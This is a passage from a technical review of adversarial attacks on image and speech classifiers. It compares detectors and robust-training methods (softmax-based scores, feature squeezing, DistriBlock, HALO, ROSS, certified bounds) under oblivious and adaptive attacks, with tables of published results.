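The results of these tests depend on whether the attacker takes the detector into account. An oblivious attacker tries only to change the classifier's answer, while an adaptive attacker also tries to keep the detector's score in its normal range. The term "white-box" can hide this difference. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the target model, but such an attacker may still know nothing about a separate detector.

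A high AUROC against oblivious attacks shows that existing attacks change the vector in detectable ways, but a new attack might not. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that one leading defence lasted less than a year, and that several defences accepted at a 2018 conference failed shortly afterwards. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* argues that it is unfair to the defender to assume an attacker who knows both the model and the defence. That objection is reasonable for a low-compute filter against off-the-shelf attacks, but MSP and entropy are so widely used that an attacker could easily guess that a detector relies on them.

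### Attacks that stop at the class boundary

Early adversarial examples often stood out because the attacks stopped soon after the label changed, when the false class was only slightly ahead of the true one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, explain that attacks that stop at a probability of about 50% are often easy to detect, because ordinary images tend to have a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP).

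Vector C, (0.50, 0.47, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), is typical of such an attack. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform vector is 0.77 nats, compared with 1.54 for a confident prediction of (0.99, 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025). MSP separates the two vectors just as well without using the other probabilities.

An attacker can keep altering an image after it has crossed the decision boundary. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) kept optimising attacked ImageNet images after the softmax confidence had reached 1. The largest logit rose to about 4,000, compared with a maximum of about 52 for genuine validation images, but the rounded softmax vector stayed the same. A check on the logits would easily catch these images.

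In a second experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two classes together. Confidence stayed at about 0.6 while the images became more likely to fool a different network. A flat vector can therefore come from a strong attack as well as a weak one. They did not try to minimise the changes to the images, so their examples show which vectors an attacker can produce but not how small a change would produce them.

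### The cost of a normal-looking vector

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this difficulty on CIFAR-10. They required each attacked image's softmax vector to diverge from the uniform vector by close to the average amount for correctly classified images. The table shows the attack's results as they tightened this requirement. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the overall change is the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

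| Allowed distance from the average divergence | Attacks that succeeded | Overall change | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 0.103 |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 0.101 |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 0.153 |

Most attacks still succeeded, but the detector made the overall change to the images 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, which lowered their quality. The success rate was higher at the strictest limit than at the one before it, so the results do not follow a steady trend. They also come from a single attack method run for at most 1,000 steps, and a better method might need smaller changes.

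Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that "Any narrow metric can be gamed" and suggest combining several detectors, so that evading all of them would require more conspicuous changes.

### Non-maximal entropy

The divergence from uniform depends heavily on the largest probability, which an attacker can raise. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, propose a score that leaves it out. Its formula matches that of complement entropy, except that it omits the predicted class ŷ instead of the correct class, which a detector cannot know:

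non-maximal entropy = −Σ_{i≠ŷ} qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_ŷ)

As before, vector A (0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.35, and vector B (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) scores 1.39, the maximum for five classes.

Unlike ordinary entropy, this score stays sensitive as MSP approaches 1. For example, the vectors (0.99, 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025) and (0.99, 0.0097, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) have ordinary entropies of 0.070 and 0.058, but non-maximal entropies of 1.39 and 0.17. But when MSP is close to 1, the score depends on very small probabilities, which ordinary training barely constrains.

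Pang and colleagues give a geometric argument for using non-maximal entropy. Suppose training makes all logits except the largest equal for every ordinary image, so that a typical image has logits of (6, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a non-maximal entropy of 1.39. The nearest point in logit space where another class ties with the top one is (3, 3, 0, 0, 0), at a distance of 4.2. Non-maximal entropy there is only 0.53, so a detector would reject the input.

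To keep the score at 1.39, the attacker must raise all four losing logits together. They equal the first logit at (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2), a distance of 5.4 from the original logits. This is a larger change than the attacker would need if the score didn't matter, and it gives every class a probability of 0.20, so the low confidence still makes the input suspicious.

This argument covers only the nearest point on the boundary. An attacker can go further, to (0, 6, 0, 0, 0), which is 8.5 away. The false class then has a probability of 0.99, non-maximal entropy returns to 1.39, and the vector is exactly what a genuine image of the false class would produce. Distances in logits are also a poor measure of how much the image has changed, because a network can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the logits.

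### Reverse cross-entropy

The argument also requires a network whose losing logits are nearly equal on ordinary images. Label smoothing could encourage this, but it would also hold the correct class's probability below 1. Pang and colleagues avoid that side effect by training the network backwards:

1. Set a target of 0 for the correct class and 1/(K − 1) for each of the others.
2. Train the network to match these targets by minimising the reverse cross-entropy, −(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠g} ln pⱼ, where g is the correct class.
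3. When the network is in use, reverse the sign of every logit before applying softmax.

A five-class network trained this way might produce logits of (−8, 0, 0, 0, 0), which give the correct class almost no probability. Reversing the signs gives (8, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a probability of 0.9987 for the correct class.

The method gives the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities because their training targets are large. With ten classes, each wrong class has a target of 1/9. If every output is within 0.0001 of its target, the wrong classes' probabilities differ by less than 0.2%. Negating the logits inverts each ratio between these probabilities but keeps it just as close to 1. Pang and colleagues prove that the correct class's final probability is then at least 0.992.

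The new training had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A ResNet-32 misclassified 7.02% of CIFAR-10 test images after the new training and 7.13% after ordinary training.

### Results against oblivious attacks

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating attacked CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second is for reverse cross-entropy. Feature density here uses only training images in the predicted class.

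| Attack | MSP | Non-maximal entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 71.5 / 92.6 | 66.9 / 91.4 | 99.7 / 98.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.0 / 0.7 | 64.6 / 70.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 16.4 / 64.1 | 37.1 / 77.8 | 84.2 / 93.9 |
| Saliency map (changes few pixels) | 99.2 / 99.5 | 27.3 / 91.9 | 85.8 / 95.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5 / 99.6 | 50.2 / 94.7 | 95.3 / 98.2 |
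| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.0 / 0.2 | 28.8 / 53.6 | 75.4 / 91.8 |

The new training improved non-maximal entropy's detection of every attack. Against Carlini–Wagner, its AUROC rose from 50.2%, which is no better than guessing, to 94.7%. But MSP already reached 99.5% on that attack with ordinary training, so non-maximal entropy added nothing there. It was more useful against the iterative attacks, where MSP often did worse than guessing.

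The high-confidence version of Carlini–Wagner pushes the false class's probability above 0.99. It reduced the AUROC of non-maximal entropy to 53.6%, even though it was not designed to evade that score. This is consistent with the gap in the geometric argument, because a confident attack can move an image deep into the false class's region, where the other classes' logits are nearly equal again. On the simpler MNIST digits, the same combination of training and score still reached 93.4%.

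MSP's AUROC of 0.0% means that the classifier was more confident on every attacked image than on any ordinary one. Reversing the score would detect that attack perfectly but would fail against the standard version of the attack.

Pang and colleagues chose feature density for their final detector, so their best results do not come from the softmax vector. Their adaptive test covers only that detector. With ordinary training, the adaptive attack gave nearly every altered image a density at least as high as the median for the training images. With reverse cross-entropy training, it did so for 88% of CIFAR-10 images but only 23% of MNIST images.

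The attack also needed larger changes after the new training. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the average change rose from 1.3 to 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 17.1 to 31.6 on MNIST. Pang and colleagues describe the resulting noise as visible to people. This is more plausible for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, where 3.9 is less than 2% of the scale.

Another version of the attack, which also aimed for high confidence, never reached the median density on either dataset. But it failed just as completely on the ordinarily trained network. The attack may have been weak, or evading both checks at once may be hard for reasons unrelated to the new training. Pang and colleagues report no attack designed to evade non-maximal entropy itself.

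### Why a fixed statistic gives way

Carlini and Wagner argued for adaptive tests in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which examines ten detection methods. Pang and colleagues report that attacks aimed at the specific detector evaded the methods they discuss. Smith and Gal describe one partial exception, a method that measures how much a network's predictions vary under dropout. They also cite Carlini and Wagner's observation that many defences that work on MNIST fail on more realistic images. Non-maximal entropy shows the same weakness.

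A fixed statistic fails because an attacker already searching for a small change that produces the wrong label can search for one that also produces a normal score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while its softmax vector has only nine independent values, so a great many possible images share the same vector.

If an attacked image has the same vector as a genuine image of the false class, no function of that vector can tell them apart, whether it is MSP, entropy, non-maximal entropy or a neural network trained on all the probabilities. The detector can still help if producing a matching vector requires a larger change to the image than fooling the classifier alone, but only an adaptive test can measure how much larger.

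### Comparing vectors before and after a change

Some detectors alter the input slightly and check whether the prediction changes. Feature squeezing compares the softmax vector of the original image with those of simplified copies, such as smoothed copies or copies with fewer colour levels. MagNet reconstructs the image with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct ordinary images. It flags the image if the reconstruction error is large or if the predictions for the original and the reconstruction differ greatly.

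These comparisons can catch an attack that leaves a normal-looking vector. Suppose the softmax vector for an attacked image is (0.98, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005) and changes to (0.30, 0.67, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) when the image is smoothed. The absolute differences add up to 1.36. For an ordinary image that starts with the same vector and changes to (0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), they add up to 0.04. Each total is twice the drop in the predicted class's probability, so in this example the other probabilities add little, and most of the new information comes from the second vector.

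In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) compare feature squeezing with entropy on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. None of the attacks targeted the detectors. The table gives AUROC in per cent, pooled over five strengths of each change.

| Change to the image | Entropy | Feature squeezing |
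|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.7 | 97.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 92.2 | 98.2 |
| Attack that relabels only cars | 45.0 | 78.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 62.1 | 65.4 |
| All of the above | 71.6 | 80.7 |

Feature squeezing helped most with the attack on cars, which leaves most of the scene's labels intact. The method needed three passes through the network instead of one. The overall figures also include random noise, so they don't measure attack detection alone. Faint noise barely affects the labels, so there is little reason for a detector to reject it.

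Adaptive attacks also weaken this kind of defence. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) describes similar alterations to speech recordings, including reconstruction with an autoencoder, and reports that they become less effective once the attacker includes them in the model under attack. The attacker must then find an input that keeps its false label both before and after the alteration.

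In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) cover one small square of the image at a time and average the entropy of the resulting vectors. Attacked images tend to have a higher average, because hiding part of the image often disturbs the false prediction.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a 7 × 7 mask, detection accuracy was 96% against the saliency-map attack and 90% against DeepFool, but 76% against projected gradient descent and 62.5% against the basic iterative method. The last two tend to produce confident false predictions, which are harder to disturb. These figures are optimistic because they chose the best threshold separately for each attack. With a less accurate classifier, detection accuracy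 fell to between 52% and 78%.

The paper compares the 76% with about 47% for adversarial training, but the two figures measure different things. A detector chooses between two answers and can score 50% by guessing, while a ten-class classifier would score 10%. The paper reports no adaptive test, in which an attacker could try to make the false prediction stable under masking. The results for the iterative attacks suggest that some already do this, although they were not designed to.

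### Disagreement between vectors

Mutual information measures disagreement between several vectors for the same input. Smith and Gal tested it on photographs of cats and dogs, using dropout to obtain 20 vectors per image. The table gives AUROC in per cent for separating attacked images from ordinary and noisy ones, and the share of attacks that changed the label. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 5.

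| Attack | Labels changed | Entropy of the average vector | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 90.0 | 7.1 | 72.8 |
| Momentum iterative method | 91.7 | 4.8 | 65.7 |
| Fast gradient method | 56.3 | 42.6 | 55.7 |

With only two classes, entropy ranks images exactly as MSP does, so mutual information gets its advantage from comparing vectors rather than from the non-maximal probabilities. The advantage also depends on the usual rule that high entropy is suspicious. The reverse rule would give an AUROC of 92.9% against the basic iterative method, higher than that of mutual information, but it would fail against attacks that stop near the decision boundary.

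Smith and Gal did not test an attack aimed at mutual information, but they report that attacks on dropout networks can still succeed with changes too small for people to notice. Their experiments with digits suggest a reason. The network classified some meaningless images confidently and with little disagreement between dropout samples, apparently because dropout explores only networks similar to the original. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of these failures.

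### Outputs that can contradict themselves

Görnhardt and colleagues replace the softmax vector with an output that can reveal contradictions. They give each class a binary code that differs from every other class's code in half its digits, and train the network to predict each digit separately. With four classes, the codes could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001.

If an input is equally likely to belong to either of the first two classes, the network should output (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), halfway between their codes. An output of (1, 1, 1, 0) doesn't match any class or mixture of classes. The closest valid probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), and the method records how far the original output was from a valid one. That distance is zero for the first output and 1.0 for the second, so the method can distinguish some contradictions from ordinary ambiguity, which a single softmax vector cannot do.

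Of three scores based on this distance, the best on the street scenes flags pixels whose distance is unusually large for their MSP and entropy. It had an overall AUROC of 80.2%, almost equal to feature squeezing's 80.7%, and needs only a single pass.

The code itself accounts for only part of the gain. In a test with a different network, entropy had an AUROC of 72.5%. Predicting each ordinary class probability separately, without softmax's requirement that they sum to one, raised this to 76.9%, and using the codes raised it to 80.4%. Removing that requirement therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement.

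The best score also varied between tasks. For a network that locates objects in photographs, the score that did best on street scenes fell to 54.3%, while another of the three reached 74.4% and feature squeezing reached 69.8%. On scenes with 150 classes, entropy and MSP did slightly better overall than the coded outputs, but no method did much better than guessing. All these attacks targeted the network's predictions and not the distance score, so the results do not show how well the score would withstand an adaptive attack.

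### Speech recognition

Pizarro and colleagues tested DistriBlock against both oblivious and adaptive attacks. A speech recogniser produces a probability vector at each moment of a recording, with one entry for each letter or word fragment. DistriBlock summarises each vector by its largest, smallest and median probability, its entropy, and its divergence from the next vector, then combines these values over the recording.

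The simplest successful detector averages the median probability over time and flags recordings with an unusual average. The median is a non-maximal probability, 0.01 for A and 0.10 for B. Across seven recognisers in four languages, this score separated one standard attack from clean speech with an average AUROC of 98.9%. Average entropy did about as well, so the median is not essential.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50%. The oblivious tests used both clean and noisy speech as ordinary examples, while the adaptive tests shown here used only clean speech. The voting detectors combine several single scores. The last column shows a separate check described below.

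| Detector | Oblivious attacks | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, filter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average median | 91.6 | 45.4 | 92.4 |
| Vote of 3 scores | 91.5 | 49.9 | 92.1 |
| Vote of 7 scores | 90.6 | 50.9 | 87.9 |
| Vote of 9 scores | 90.0 | 60.5 | 87.6 |
| Neural network using all the scores | 92.6 | 54.1 | 96.6 |

Under the adaptive attack, most of the detectors did roughly as well as guessing. Much of the apparent benefit of combining nine scores came from one German recogniser. Its detector was right 90% of the time, while those for the other six recognisers averaged 55.6%. Combining detectors, as Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested, therefore gave little protection here, perhaps because all nine scores come from the same vectors.

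Evading the detector required much louder noise than the standard attack. Against the average-median score, the adaptive attack's noise was 5 to 18 decibels quieter than the speech, compared with 31 to 54 decibels for the standard attack. Pizarro and colleagues use this difference in the filter check, which removes noise and high frequencies from the recording, transcribes it again and measures how much the text changes. A false transcript tends to change more than a genuine one.

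The check also worked when the ordinary recordings contained background noise, with average accuracies between 85.7% and 94.6%, even though this noise was at least as loud as the attack noise for most of the recognisers. Other versions of the adaptive attack added less noise, but most of the resulting recordings failed to evade the detector.

The filter check uses the transcript, not the probability vectors. The adaptive recordings in the table were designed to evade the vector scores, so they are an oblivious attack on the filter check, meaning one that wasn't designed to evade it.

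## Adversarial tests of uncertainty and novelty scores

An attacker can also target the score that a system uses to decide whether to trust a prediction. This can cause three kinds of failure:

- An unfamiliar input gets a high score, so the system accepts it.
- A familiar input gets a low score, so the system rejects it.
- A prediction keeps its label but its confidence becomes misleading, so that wrong predictions look safer than right ones.

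*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down in unusual conditions. An attack could make fog look like an ordinary road, so that the car keeps its speed, or make an ordinary road look unusual, so that it slows down for no reason.

### One weakness in many scores

Because MSP, entropy and GEN all measure how far a vector is from uniform, an alteration that concentrates the probabilities can fool all three.

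Suppose a small change to an image doubles every difference between its logits. Vector B, (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), becomes (0.90, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). MSP rises from 0.60 to 0.90, entropy falls from 1.23 to 0.46 nats, and the GEN sum falls from 4.0 to 3.5. All three scores always shift toward higher confidence when the gaps between logits widen by the same factor, because this raises the combined probability of the top class, the top two classes, the top three, and so on. Shannon entropy and the full GEN sum cannot increase when that happens, because both are concave functions that treat all classes alike.

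The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of these scores a system uses. Lyons Keenan and colleagues rely on this in their tests, which use a single attack that pushes the vector towards or away from uniform.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) measures the damage from attacks on ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. In each cell, the first figure is for attacks that lower the scores of familiar images, and the second is for attacks that raise the scores of unfamiliar ones. Each limit is the most an attack can change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

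| Score | Limit of 2 | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.4 / 57.8 | 48.7 / 25.1 | 27.9 / 3.8 |
| GEN | 72.0 / 56.9 | 52.4 / 24.1 | 26.0 / 3.5 |
| Energy score | 72.3 / 55.2 | 51.2 / 22.9 | 20.8 / 3.2 |

At a perturbation limit of 8, altered unfamiliar images outscored familiar ones in more than 96% of pairs. GEN, which uses the whole vector, was slightly better than MSP against the weakest attack on familiar images but slightly worse against the strongest. The energy score's performance fell just as far, so the problem is not limited to softmax probabilities. Rejecting images with the highest scores would not help, because an attacker could aim for a typical score.

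### The same label with misleading confidence

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. A user who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack, but a selective classifier would accept wrong predictions and reject correct ones.

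The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), in per cent, for an EfficientNet classifier on ImageNet. Lower is better. The limits here are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.005 is about 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Largest pixel change | Attacker sees only predicted labels | Attacker knows the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.0005 | 7.9 | 29.2 |
| 0.005 | 18.5 | 55.3 |
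| 0.05 | 30.1 | not tested |

The classifier's accuracy was 77.67% throughout, so its error rate, e, was 22.3%. Ranking predictions at random would give an average AURC of 22.3%. The worst possible ranking, with every error above every correct prediction, would give e(1 − ln e), or 55.8%. The attacker with full knowledge raised the AURC to within half a percentage point of that. Almost all of the attacked classifier's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

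These changes can be very small because the attack only has to change the order of the scores, without pushing any image across a class boundary. The attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, which may be difficult on a large scale, though Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an attacker could use another accurate model as a guide. Some attackers might not care which predictions are correct. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise its model's confidence in every loan approval.

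Using several vectors gave only partial protection. With a limit of 0.005 and an attacker who saw only labels, the AURC of a single ResNet-50 rose from 7.0% to 43.7%, while that of an ensemble of five rose from 6.4% to 27.9%. The researchers also tested entropy computed from several dropout passes. Attacking the MSP of one ordinary pass damaged this score more than attacking the entropy directly, except with the smallest changes, which is consistent with the shared weakness. Standard adversarial training gave no significant protection.

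An attacker can also make the damage harder to notice by giving each input a random confidence target. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes this version of the attack, which does less harm but produces a more natural spread of confidence.

An attacker who sees the whole vector can measure how every small change to an input affects the score, whereas a label changes only when the input crosses a class boundary. The vector also helps someone copy the classifier, as Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s suggests. Returning only the top class, or rounding the probabilities, makes it harder to attack the score or copy the classifier. But it doesn't prevent attacks on confidence, because an attacker who sees only labels can use other networks to predict how the scores will change. It also removes the small probabilities that honest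 users need to compute entropy or GEN.

### Training against both kinds of novelty attack

HALO trains a network to keep its vector stable on familiar images and on outliers. It combines the matching term from TRADES with a form of outlier exposure:

familiar loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β × max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) + γ × helper loss

outlier loss = KL(p(x) ‖ u) + β × max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

total loss = familiar loss + η × outlier loss

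Here x′ is any version of x altered within the size limit, and u is the uniform vector. The default settings are β = 3, γ = 0.5 and η = 2. Unlike the usual outlier loss, KL(p ‖ u) always falls when entropy rises.

If the divergence between p(x) and p(x′) were zero, the two vectors would be identical, and so would any score computed from them. In practice, the divergence becomes small but not zero, and only for the alterations found during training.

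The helper loss, taken from earlier work on adversarial training, uses images changed by twice the usual amount. It trains the network to give each one the label that an ordinary network gives the same image after the usual change. This discourages the network from holding its predictions constant far beyond the size limit. Holding them constant that far tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

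Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show why training needs attacks on both familiar points and outliers. A network trained against attacks on only one kind of point remained vulnerable to attacks on the other, while training against both protected it against both kinds of attack.

In the main tests, the attacker knew the network and could change each pixel value by up to 8. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over the six collections that Stoica and colleagues used. ATOM adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and trains on altered outliers. ATD trains a separate detector on the features of a robust classifier.

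| Training method | No attack | Attack on familiar images | Attack on unfamiliar images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

Outlier exposure and ATOM had the best results without an attack, but ATOM resisted only attacks on unfamiliar images, and outlier exposure did not resist attacks on either familiar or unfamiliar ones. HALO did best under attack on five of the six collections. On the sixth, MNIST digits, ATD reached 95.5% and HALO 77.1% when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked.

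### What the score adds, and what training costs

A separate comparison changed only the score computed from the trained HALO network. The table again gives AUROC in per cent.

| Score | No attack | Attack on familiar images | Attack on unfamiliar images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 61.8 |
| Energy score | 91.1 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 62.7 |
| GEN | 91.1 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 62.7 |

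GEN beat MSP by 0.8 to 1.5 points, a small gain compared with the gain from the training itself. On the undefended networks, GEN's AUROC against attacks on unfamiliar images was 3.5%. GEN's lead over MSP under attack may also depend on the attack used, which targeted distance from the uniform distribution in general rather than GEN's own formula.

HALO classified 84.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. This is roughly 11 points lower than the figure of about 95% that Galil and El-Yaniv report for an ordinary ResNet-18, although the training schedules may differ. Most of this gap comes from adversarial training in general. A TRADES network with similar accuracy under attack (48.0%, compared with 47.6% for HALO) classified 80.6% of ordinary images correctly.

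Several checks suggest that weak gradients do not explain HALO's results. Tripling the number of attack steps from 40 to 120 lowered average AUROC by less than 0.1 points. Attacks transferred from ATD and gradient-free attacks were weaker than the main attack, whereas networks with misleading gradients often do worse against such attacks.

The method performed much worse on harder data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, average AUROC was 77.2% without an attack, 52.0% when only one kind of image was attacked and 30.1% when both were. The number of classes explains only part of the drop, because training on just the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 improved results only modestly. On TinyImageNet, AUROC under attacks on one kind of image was between 46% and 60%, even with a limit of only 2.

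### Smoothing scores without retraining

Stoica and colleagues' method, ROSS, leaves the classifier unchanged. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an input, computes an existing score for each, and takes the median. It also measures how widely the scores vary, using their median absolute deviation (MAD):

ROSS = min(t, median) + max(0, median − t) × (1 + λ/MAD)

The threshold t is the value that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed, and λ is usually 0.05. Suppose t is 0.60 and an image's median MSP is 0.90. Its ROSS score is 2.40 if its MAD is 0.01 and 1.05 if its MAD is 0.10. The bonus for stable scores applies only above the threshold, because some unfamiliar images have stable but low scores.

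With GEN as the base score, ROSS had an AUROC of about 79% on CIFAR-10 for both attack directions at a limit of 2, and about 72% at a limit of 4. At a limit of 8, it fell to 56.9% when the attack lowered the scores of familiar inputs and 54.3% when it raised the scores of unfamiliar ones. PRO, an earlier method that tests how far a small change to an input can lower the model's confidence, had AUROCs of 56.0% and 10.5% against the same two attacks.

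Any comparison of these results must account for the size limit. ROSS at a limit of 2 and HALO at a limit of 8 have almost the same AUROC on the same type of network and image collections, but HALO withstood changes four times as large. ROSS has the advantage of keeping the original classifier's accuracy. Its 25 passes took only about 1.2 times as long as one when a graphics processor ran them together.

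Adding more noise increases robustness but worsens detection of ordinary unfamiliar images. The table shows ROSS's AUROC with GEN, in per cent. Noise is given as the standard deviation of the noise added to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Noise | No attack | Attack on unfamiliar images, limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

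The main attacks targeted the base score without the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS, but it was weaker, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can always choose the simpler attack, so this result may mean only that the attack on ROSS needed improvement.

Attacks that account for every part of a defence can be more damaging. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests such an attack at a limit of 8 on three anomaly-detection datasets. The defended detector's AUROC was between 55.4% and 67.1%, and the attack was stronger than a standard one on two of the datasets.

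The method in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) improves a network's features instead of its probability vector. It raised average AUROC over ATD by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on CIFAR-100. These averages combine five attacks with a test without an attack, so they do not measure the same thing as the HALO or ROSS results.

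### Certified low confidence far from the data

A certificate covers every possible change within its limit, including changes that no known attack would find. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein obtain one by mixing the softmax vector with the uniform vector:

adjusted pᵢ = (r × pᵢ + 1/K) / (r + 1)

Here r is the estimated density of familiar inputs at x divided by the estimated density of unfamiliar inputs at x. With ten classes and an original probability of 1, the adjusted probability is 0.99 if r is 100 and 0.11 if r is 0.01. The adjustment never changes which class ranks first.

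Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and the Gaussians for unfamiliar inputs are wider. The density for familiar inputs therefore falls faster far from the data, and r approaches zero. Meinke and Hein prove that every class's probability then approaches 1/K, however confident the original network is. This removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks. The theorem also gives a distance beyond which the probabilities are as close to uniform as the user wants.

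The same formula can certify a whole region around an input. The proof assumes that every point in the region is as close as possible to the familiar Gaussians and as far as possible from the unfamiliar ones, which gives the largest possible r. To test the method, Meinke and Hein found regions around 200 images of random noise where it guaranteed an MSP of at most 1.1/K. Within these regions, an attack always made an ordinary CIFAR-10 network more confident than it was on the median familiar image. The attack also succeeded every time against a network trained with outlier exposure.

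Accuracy fell slightly, with the error rate rising from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. The guarantee works well around random noise. Its main limitation is with photographs resembling the training data, for which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that it was not useful when the limit was on how much each pixel could change.

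### Interval bounds around a given image

Bitterwolf and colleagues instead calculate how confident a network could become anywhere within a chosen distance of an image. They give each pixel a range of possible values and carry the ranges through the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The last layer gives an upper limit on the difference between each pair of logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than d, then

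MSP ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−d))

With ten classes, this limit is 23% when d is 1 and 94% when d is 5. The calculated ranges are usually far too wide for an ordinary network because they ignore that units depend on the same pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to make the limits small on outliers. The GOOD-100 version does this for every outlier, while GOOD-80 does it only for the easiest 80% in each batch and trains for low confidence on the unaltered versions of the rest.

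The table gives results in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The attack limit was 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. ACET, which Hein and colleagues developed, trains networks to have low confidence on attacked outliers.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, under attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
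| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The lowest AUROC an attacker could cause lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC measured under attack. For GOOD-100, these two values are almost equal, so the certificate is tight, but the guaranteed AUROC is only slightly better than random guessing. ACET may be much more robust than its guaranteed AUROC of zero suggests, because interval bounds can underestimate robustness.

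Accuracy fell only slightly, whereas networks certified to keep the right label on familiar images usually lose much more. The training outliers included some images from CIFAR-10's own classes, which helps explain why GOOD-100 detected ordinary unfamiliar images so poorly. House numbers are easier to distinguish from other images. On them, GOOD-100 reached 96.3% accuracy and guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3% for all four unfamiliar collections at a limit of 0.03.

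An upper limit on MSP also sets a lower limit on entropy, because if no probability exceeds m, entropy is at least −ln m. For a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD-80's MSP was certified to stay below 22.7%, so its entropy must stay above 1.48 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30. The certificate does not cover familiar images, so an attacker could still make those look unfamiliar.

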